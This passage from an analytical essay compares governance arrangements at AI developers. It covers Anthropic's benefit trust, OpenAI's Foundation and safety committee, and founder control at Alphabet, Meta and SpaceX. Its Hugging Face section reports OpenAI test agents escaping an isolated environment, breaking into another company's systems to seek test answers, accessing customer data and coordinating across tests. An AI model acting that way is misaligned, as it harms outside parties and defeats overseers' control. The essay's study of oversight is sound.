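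If some of the trust's directors sided with the chief executive, the trustees could remove and replace them. The four trustees vote a single share and might agree on this within hours, but finding good replacements takes much longer, as the months without a successor to Kreps suggest. If the trustees removed directors before replacements were ready, each empty seat would strengthen the founders' three directors. With rivals only a month behind, the chief executive might release the model before the trustees had finished replacing directors.

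A new majority could still withdraw the model afterwards, or dismiss him. That might limit the damage, but it would be too late for anyone whose electricity an attacker had already cut off. The trustees would do better to keep a list of people who have agreed to join the board at short notice.

The power to replace directors could also work as a threat. A chief executive who expected a new board to dismiss him would have good reason to settle with the trustees first. But the threat would be weaker if he thought his staff would get the dismissal reversed, as OpenAI's staff and investors did in 2023.

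### Who could overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which they lose if they join a rival (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Some check on the trustees makes sense. They are a handful of people with other commitments who choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company elected them. They could be badly wrong about a model, or a future group could use its control of the board for its own ends. Many employees know far more about the models than the trustees do, and some joined because they worry about the dangers of AI. Employees might refuse to support founders who wanted to overrule the trustees for revenue.

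However, employees have so much money at stake in their shares and options that, in the power-grid case, the people best placed to overrule the trustees would also be among those who would lose most from a delay. The arrangement therefore protects the trustees from outside investors much better than from the company's founders and staff.

Critics had previously worried mostly about investors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It argued that few people get such a design right the first time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats.

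*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, replied that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust is meant to resist people with enormous sums at stake, so it would be worth little if they could abolish it. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but pointed out the same "kill switch".

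The charter protected the trust more than critics had feared. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, found that changing the trust's powers through the charter required approval from 75% of the board as well as a large stockholder vote. On a full board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the trust would have to agree to weaken it. In the September 2026 version, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust's own agreement.

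The founders' new share changes the calculation again. Removing the trust reportedly requires 85% of the vote. If that means 85% of the general vote, investors can't reach it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. The founders couldn't reach it alone either, because they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, though their own Class A shares would supply some of these.

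Under those terms, the founders could still abolish the trust with enough support from other shareholders, but investors can no longer do so whenever it gets in their way. A founder who wanted to override the trustees on a single decision would probably find it easier to ask the staff for support.

### Secrecy, vacancies and known uses

For three years Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to have confidence in the company without publishing the agreement that governed it. As loops pointed out in early October, outsiders could not rule out a separate voting agreement that bound the trust to appoint particular directors. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as public exhibits on October 26, according to Rijo, so the criticism no longer applies to the trust agreement itself. But the company published them only as part of its listing, when it was asking investors for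 money, long after the public had begun relying on the trust.

The vacancies are harder to excuse. Two of the five trustee positions were empty before Stubbs joined, and one still was at the end of October. The trust can't blame investors or founders for the board seat left open for months, since filling it is the trust's main job. A body whose power depends on having four of the seven directors should treat an empty seat as urgent, even though a careful search takes time and the trustees may have wanted someone without ties to Anthropic's many customers and competitors.

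The trust's visible actions have been appointing directors and giving advice. Anthropic has consulted it on changes to the company's safety policy, and the company's 2026 Public Benefit Report closes with commentary from the trust (Anthropic, 2026). Appointing directors is a real exercise of power, but it doesn't show what would happen if the trustees and the founders disagreed.

Private advice could matter more than this record suggests, since trustees who talk a chief executive out of a mistake have no reason to announce it. Anthropic's decision to limit the rollout of its Mythos model is the sort of caution the trust is supposed to encourage, but it is evidence of the trust's power only if management would not have made that decision without the trustees. The company could provide better evidence by publishing, after a delay, the trustees' advice on major releases, including the advice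 it rejected.

### After the founders leave

The trust would become much stronger if at least five of the seven founders left. Their special share would then disappear, leaving the trust, whose own share has no expiry date, as the only body with lasting control over a majority of the board.

Once that happens, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once commonly used such "staggered" boards to discourage hostile takeovers. An investor who bought most of the shares could replace only some of the directors each year, and could never replace those the trust elects. But ordinary shareholders would also need longer to remove a bad director.

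This protection may come too late. The founders could stay for decades, while Anthropic expects AI to become far more powerful within a few years. During those few years, the trust will have to work alongside founders who control the general vote and have the loyalty of many staff.

The prospectus also provides for the trust's share to pass to someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the public could not enforce those provisions in court, and the share's new holder could replace most of the directors.

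## Nonprofit control: the OpenAI Foundation

In November 2023, investors had no formal say over OpenAI's board. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors chose their own successors. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. According to Stokel-Walker, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within days the directors reinstated him, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

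Nobody seriously disputed the board's formal authority over Altman's job, but in practice the employees had the power to decide whether he kept it, even though they had no vote.

### Why the board lost

Tallarita's explanation is that the company was worth little without its staff. The employees also had their own money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman.

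Other people blame the board's tactics and think a better-prepared board could have won. The board warned Microsoft only minutes beforehand and went through two interim chief executives in three days. It never gave employees any evidence for its accusation, so they had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who would not explain themselves.

Altman's supporters think the board was wrong. According to OpenAI's summary of the later review, the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust. The summary said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. If his supporters are right, the employees corrected a mistake, and they might respond differently to a board that stopped a dangerous model and published its reasons.

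These explanations are compatible, and the events of 2023 can't show how much each one mattered, because the board never tried making its case. But whatever the employees' reasons, their threat to leave worked only because they had somewhere else to go. They still do, and they now have more money at stake, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, about ten times as much as in 2023.

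### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and OpenAI completed a very different restructuring on October 28, 2025. The attorneys general had secured 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a critique by a coalition that had opposed the original proposal.

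The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft kept 27%, and employees and other investors held about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI has since raised another $122 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if the company did so entirely by issuing new shares, the Foundation's stake has fallen to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion.

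The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, rather than through the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint directors. It can also remove them. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can do so too, but the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. Investors could therefore remove a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

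OpenAI recorded its commitments in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the earlier example, most PBC directors could weigh the $5 billion cost of the delay against the danger of a blackout, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders.

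The money could still affect their decision indirectly. A director might argue that $5 billion would pay for safety research, or that humanity would suffer if a less careful rival took the lead. Such arguments are sometimes right, so a court would struggle to tell a sincere one from an excuse. The rule also covers only "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

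*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the restructuring, faults OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement. This may matter less than it seems, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

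In return, the nonprofit gave up managing the business itself and its right to all profits above a cap, which had limited investors to at most 100 times their original stake. The new structure has no cap. Instead, the Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when the public might need caution.

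The Foundation's existing stake has the same effect. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion that it could have given away, whereas Anthropic's trust would lose nothing. The Foundation's directors don't own the shares themselves, but a director who believes that the Foundation's grants will help cure diseases has an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

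OpenAI also had to keep its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. In the race model described earlier, a company that meant this would have little reason to skimp on safety, because it wouldn't much mind losing. But the promise is not in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain does not consider it legally binding, and OpenAI has said little about how it would carry out the promise.

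### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's strongest power over a dangerous model belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Kolter cannot join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings.

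In the power-grid case, the committee could directly overrule a decision by Altman to release the model. Anthropic's trustees would have to rely on the directors they had appointed, and might need all four of them. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to an urgent decision. Halting a release is also less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing Altman was, because employees may lose money but would keep their leader.

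However, the committee can halt only what it knows about. The memorandum entitles Kolter to the safety information that the company's board receives, but that won't include an inconclusive test result if managers never take it to the board. The committee can ask for more, since its job includes reviewing the company's safety practices, but it has to know what to ask about.

The committee's powers also depend partly on the Foundation's board, which set them out in a written resolution in September 2024. The board must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to them. The memorandum doesn't explicitly require his consent, but he could argue in court that a serious cut to these powers broke OpenAI's promise to let the committee keep its power to halt releases.

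In May 2026, Kolter testified about the committee's work in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He also said it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain.

This is the best public evidence that the committee has some real authority. Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee well, but he was under oath, so his account deserves more weight than a press release. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came in September, after he testified. Managers would have little reason to resist a week's delay to finish a test. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

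### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation's board would presumably need six votes to dismiss the company's directors. Even if the two directors who serve only the Foundation voted in favor, at least four of the other nine would have to vote to dismiss fellow members of the company's board. Any member of the safety committee other than the two Foundation-only directors also sits on both boards.

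Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run banks that buy OpenAI's products. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. Such ties make it harder to describe the board as independent, though they don't always favour a quick release, since a blackout would hurt a bank too. The memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its own members count as independent.

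One argument for some overlap between the two boards is that directors who sit on the company's board hear about its plans early, while a completely separate board might hear only what managers chose to report. But an observer can hear the same discussions without owing any duty to shareholders. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

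The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, on September 9. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions, so his appointment gives the Foundation alignment expertise that Anthropic's trust now lacks. But OpenAI met the requirement by adding a director rather than removing anyone from the company's board, so nine people still sit on both boards.

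In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

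Some readers doubted that Christiano could change much. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such ties had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity. Others asked whether he would speak out if the committee failed, since he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI and had not said so publicly. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and said that he owned no OpenAI shares. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations there and anything involving OpenAI. The centre will therefore lose his expertise on that work.

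The committee may need staff even more than it needs new members. Its members are part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run its grants, and still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

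The company's own safety teams know the models best, but they work for Altman, and a committee that depends on them will find it hard to notice what they have missed or played down. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The board could therefore already ask for its own team of model testers. If it has not done so, the directors are more to blame than any limit on their legal powers.

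OpenAI has also kept important terms secret by not publishing the September 2024 resolution, the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or the agreement on staff and resources. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so he can check whether it matches what OpenAI promised, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account. OpenAI's main safety framework, last updated in April 2025, does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

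### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents should have stayed in an isolated environment. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test's answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

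Not For Private Gain pieced together the following timeline from OpenAI's reports and press coverage:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team notices that agents from separate tests are communicating with one another, but does not understand the significance |
| June 27 | Staff trace suspicious activity to the cyberattack tests and advise that stopping them "was not required" |
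| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and realised only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it. Its system for monitoring what models write as they reason was not running on these tests.

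This does not show that OpenAI's staff knew an attack was coming. A large lab probably sees many strange events that lead to nothing serious, and the important ones are easier to identify afterwards. The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and seen agents crash a server. An employee also admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

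OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation. It has not said whether the committee knew about the warning signs before the attack or about the decision to resume the tests. If the members knew and allowed the tests to continue, they made a serious mistake. Given how long OpenAI took to understand what was happening, it seems more likely that the company failed to tell the committee about the kind of problem it exists to handle, and adding a new member would not fix that failure.

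The committee's power to halt a release didn't help, because the harm came from models that OpenAI had not released. The committee could have used other powers, since its remit covers the development of models and it can require safety measures. The directors' duty to consider only the mission, which is the strictest safety rule in OpenAI's charter, may not have helped either. If staff restarted the tests without asking the board, the duty had no effect on the most important safety decision of the summer, because directors can't apply it to a decision that never reaches them.

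To prevent a repeat, the committee could require staff to tell Kolter directly, within a day, about any sign that a model had escaped its test environment, and to stop the test until he replied. The committee would then hear about problems even if managers didn't recognise their importance.

### Who can enforce the mission

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million when it was purely a nonprofit, sued to enforce its mission. His lawyer told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". Musk asked for $134 billion and for OpenAI to become a nonprofit again (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

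The verdict is weak evidence about whether OpenAI has served its mission. A jury can reject a donor's claim for reasons that have little to do with the public, such as what the charity promised him or how long he waited to sue. Musk also owns a competitor, so he would have gained from OpenAI's defeat even if the public hadn't. But if a founding donor with almost unlimited money for lawyers can't enforce a charity's purpose, an ordinary ChatGPT user has little hope of doing so. The trial was more useful to the public as a source of information, since without it Kolter might never have said how often his committee had asked for a delay.

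Enforcement is therefore mostly up to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", although only the voters of a state with about a million people elect her. The specific promises in the agreements give both officials a stronger basis for action than general charity law does. California's attorney general can take disputes about the memorandum to a court in San Francisco.

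When the restructuring went through, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On November 16, 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

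OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta could use the same laws against a developer with no nonprofit parent, so even a complete victory might not establish what the Foundation owes the public. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000,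 which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each person OpenAI misled could produce a far larger sum, but an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more.

The dispute also casts doubt on whether the memorandum's information rights work in practice. OpenAI had agreed to make senior managers available to Bonta's office every quarter and to provide timely information about its operations. Bonta still had to issue a subpoena in September, and he alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with redacted documents and material that was already public. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

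### The mission report and the stock market

The public has a weaker right to information. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and none had appeared by early September. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had and what it knew about the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum doesn't require any of these details, so a report about grants and medical breakthroughs might satisfy it.

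OpenAI may have to publish its contract with the committee if it lists on the stock market. Anthropic published its trust agreement only when it was about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, data and children (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

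A listing would also bring in shareholders who expect growth, and OpenAI has not confirmed that all of the Foundation's powers would survive it. The memorandum gives those powers some protection. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. The notice would give him time to go to court, but it does not let him veto the change. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the special shares, and nine of that board's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company those shares control.

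## Founder control: Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) choose the directors through supervoting shares that carry ten votes each, and no trust or foundation has authority over the boards. Founder control protects the companies from impatient investors, but it also makes the public depend on the judgment of a few individuals.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

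Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. Its founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 900, with one vote each. The founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%, but owns only 10% of the company. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company and holds all its ten-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is:

10*s* / (1 + 9*s*)

This is more than half whenever *s* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

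Meta fits this formula closely. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 2.196 billion one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares. Zuckerberg controls nearly all of the ten-vote shares, which carry 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes. The non-voting stock that Meta began offering in October reduces his share of the company but not his share of the votes.

Alphabet has used non-voting stock for years. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) lists 5.438 billion non-voting shares, about 45% of all its stock. Because these shares carry no votes, supervoting shares worth only about 5.9% of the company are enough for a majority. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than that in supervoting shares. They also own non-voting shares, and PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page about a shareholder proposal, puts their combined stake at under 11%. Brin had about 360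 million non-voting shares in February, according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), and could sell them all without losing any votes.

| Company | Founder | Share of votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (April 2026) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% (27.4% and 25.3%) | Under 11% |
| Meta (April 2026) | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% |
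| SpaceX (June 2026) | Elon Musk | 82.3% | 42.5% before the listing |

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the founders' voting figures. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if the two disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, gives Musk's voting figure, and the Reuters journalists Sen, Kerber and McGee report his economic stake. Other published estimates of his share of the votes range from 79% to 88%.

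### What founder control protects

Meta's board argues that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. At an ordinary company, an activist investor (a fund that buys shares and campaigns for changes) could try to replace directors who withheld the model in the power-grid case. At Meta, the campaign would fail even if every shareholder except Mark Zuckerberg joined it, because together they have only 39.2% of the votes.

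In May 2026, a shareholder proposal to end Meta's unequal voting rights failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as his board recommended, at least two-thirds of the other votes must have been in favour.

A founder can also accept losses that might get another chief executive fired. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The same freedom could let a founder be more cautious. If the $5 billion delay in the earlier example happened at Meta, Zuckerberg's share of the cost would be about $675 million. He could afford that, and nobody could dismiss him for it. But SpaceX's losses come from trying to build AI faster, so they don't show that Musk would accept losses for the sake of safety.

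Founder control also helps anyone judging these companies by making responsibility clearer. Zuckerberg can't use the need to satisfy investors as an excuse nearly as easily as OpenAI's managers can, so his decisions are better evidence of his own priorities.

Giving ordinary shareholders more power might not make a company more careful. At the same meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Meta to report annually on the risks of using outside data improperly in its AI, including risks to the public. The proposal won 10.2% of the vote. If every share voted, that was only about a quarter of the votes Zuckerberg didn't control, so the proposal would probably have failed without him too. It concerned data rather than dangerous capabilities, but the result gives little reason to expect other investors to restrain a reckless founder.

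### When the founder is wrong

At most companies with supervoting shares, the board can dismiss the chief executive, even if the founder can then replace the board. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that SpaceX's board lacks this power. Only the holders of the company's ten-vote Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, as Wang and Binnie first reported for Reuters. Musk controls those shares, so no one can remove him without his consent, as investors complained in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes.

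In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned" (quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026)). He now has more than three times that share of the votes at SpaceX.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to the arrangement before the listing. Its *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) points out that the Class B shares' extra rights have no expiry date. The council wanted them to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. It also objected to rules that let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3% of it, and that push other disputes towards arbitration. For comparison, a shareholder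 in a listed Delaware PBC needs at most $2 million of stock to enforce the directors' balancing duty.

People outside the company can still sue it. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, reports that SpaceX has set aside more than $350 million for probable legal costs. The disputes include cases over patents, privacy and sexualised deepfakes that Grok produced. The prospect of such costs may encourage some caution, but a lawsuit normally comes after the harm.

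Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, give four reasons for investors to worry even if they think Musk is the best person to run the company. The first is that he could take too much of its value for himself, for example by keeping business opportunities offered to SpaceX. This would mostly hurt investors, but the other three reasons also matter to people who own no shares.

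One risk of founder control is that a good leader can get worse. Musk is in his mid-fifties and could still control SpaceX in his eighties. If he died or became incapable, his votes would presumably pass to his heirs or trustees, whom the prospectus doesn't name. Anyone who trusts Musk with powerful AI would therefore also have to trust whoever gets his votes.

A founder who controls a company may also give it little attention. SpaceX has promised not to remove Musk, but he has not promised to spend any particular amount of time there. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that he spent long periods away from Tesla while he was buying Twitter and later while he was working for the US government. If he is similarly absent from SpaceX, whichever subordinate is paying attention may end up deciding whether to release a model, and the public may not know who that is.

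The last is that Musk could sell most of his shares and keep control. He can elect a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, however few Class B shares are left. If the chance of a blackout in the earlier example were 10% rather than 3%, an immediate release would cost shareholders $10 billion on average, compared with $5 billion for the delay, so even a purely selfish shareholder would prefer to wait. A founder with 42.5% of the company would lose about $2.1 billion on average by releasing the model anyway. A founder who had kept only 1% of the company would lose $50 million on average, and might gladly accept that loss to beat a rival.

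Founder control therefore makes a company's conduct depend more on one person's character. It lets a careful founder resist pressure that most boards would give in to, but it also lets a careless founder ignore warnings and keep a job that most chief executives would lose for doing so.

### Does the same argument apply to Anthropic?

Investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders either, and the gap between the founders' voting power and their financial stake is even wider than at Meta. The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth in the company but would still keep 50.1% of the general vote.

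If Zuckerberg's board tried to dismiss him, he could replace its members, whereas Anthropic's founders can't use their votes to replace the four directors that the trust chooses. Those four could dismiss Dario Amodei, at least on paper. The founders may also disagree with one another. Their special share disappears if too few of them remain, so it is less likely than Musk's shares to pass to an unknown heir.

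The objection to founder control is therefore weaker at Anthropic, but only while the trust keeps its board seats filled and the directors it appoints are willing to oppose the founders. After the trust's appointees lost their majority in May, Anthropic was closer to an ordinary founder-controlled company than its charter suggested.

### Who can halt a release

By its own account, Google DeepMind has several internal safety bodies. According to Google (2026), its Launch Review forum approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures.

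It is unclear which of these bodies, if any, could stop a release that senior executives wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) made this one of its main criticisms of Google DeepMind. Seven outside experts graded AI companies for the index, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

Alphabet's board could provide some independent oversight. Seven of its ten directors, including the chair, are independent by the company's definition, and in October 2025 the board set up a committee for legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The board and its committees can hire outside advisers without asking management. In the power-grid case, directors could hire their own experts to examine the test results, which would give the board the separate source of information it needs. But they would first have to know about the results, and the committee has to oversee the rest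 of Alphabet's business as well as AI.

Alphabet also differs from Meta and SpaceX in that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a controlling founder. Page and Brin could have him dismissed if he insisted on a reckless release. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls whether he is replaced.

The safety framework Meta published in February 2025 left release decisions to a group of the company's own leaders, who could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta has since expanded the framework, but the Future of Life Institute still recommends that the company set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework. Two board committees oversee parts of Meta's AI work, one covering privacy and whether products comply with the law, and the other covering strategic risks. Eleven of the twelve directors Meta nominated in 2026 are independent by its definition,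 but all of them need Zuckerberg's votes to be re-elected every year.

Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board in December 2025 and now helps run the company's computing projects. Her move raises the same concern about independence as the Anthropic trustee's decision to take a job at Anthropic, though nothing suggests she did anything wrong.

xAI has the weakest known arrangements. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision about whether to release a model. If that is right, xAI's staff could discover that the model in the power-grid case was dangerous without setting off any process that might stop it. xAI may have safety staff whom it has not told the public about, but outsiders can't rely on a team they have no evidence of.

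None of the three companies has a publicly known body, independent of executives and founders, that can halt a release. Founder-controlled companies still seem able to improve or decline. In the index's latest edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though neither company's controlling founder had changed.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders were already concerned about corporate control when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and they got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google did not publish the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it was independent or even active.

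The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. In May 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had sought a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google rejected the idea, and DeepMind's leaders told staff that spring that the talks were over. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products.

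DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It lost £477 million in 2019, its parent waived a debt of about £1.1 billion that year, and it relied on Google for computing power. Its researchers could have resigned, but they would have left behind the technology they wanted to protect. The best time to demand a separate structure was before the sale, when the founders could have refused to sell.

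Pressure from investors doesn't fully explain Google's refusal, because Page and Brin had enough votes to defeat any shareholder revolt. Google had an obvious business reason, since it would have kept paying for research it no longer controlled. It could also have argued that independence wouldn't necessarily make DeepMind accountable to the public. A separate DeepMind might have answered mainly to its own founders, and whether that would have been safer depends on who would have supervised them.

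### Meta's Oversight Board

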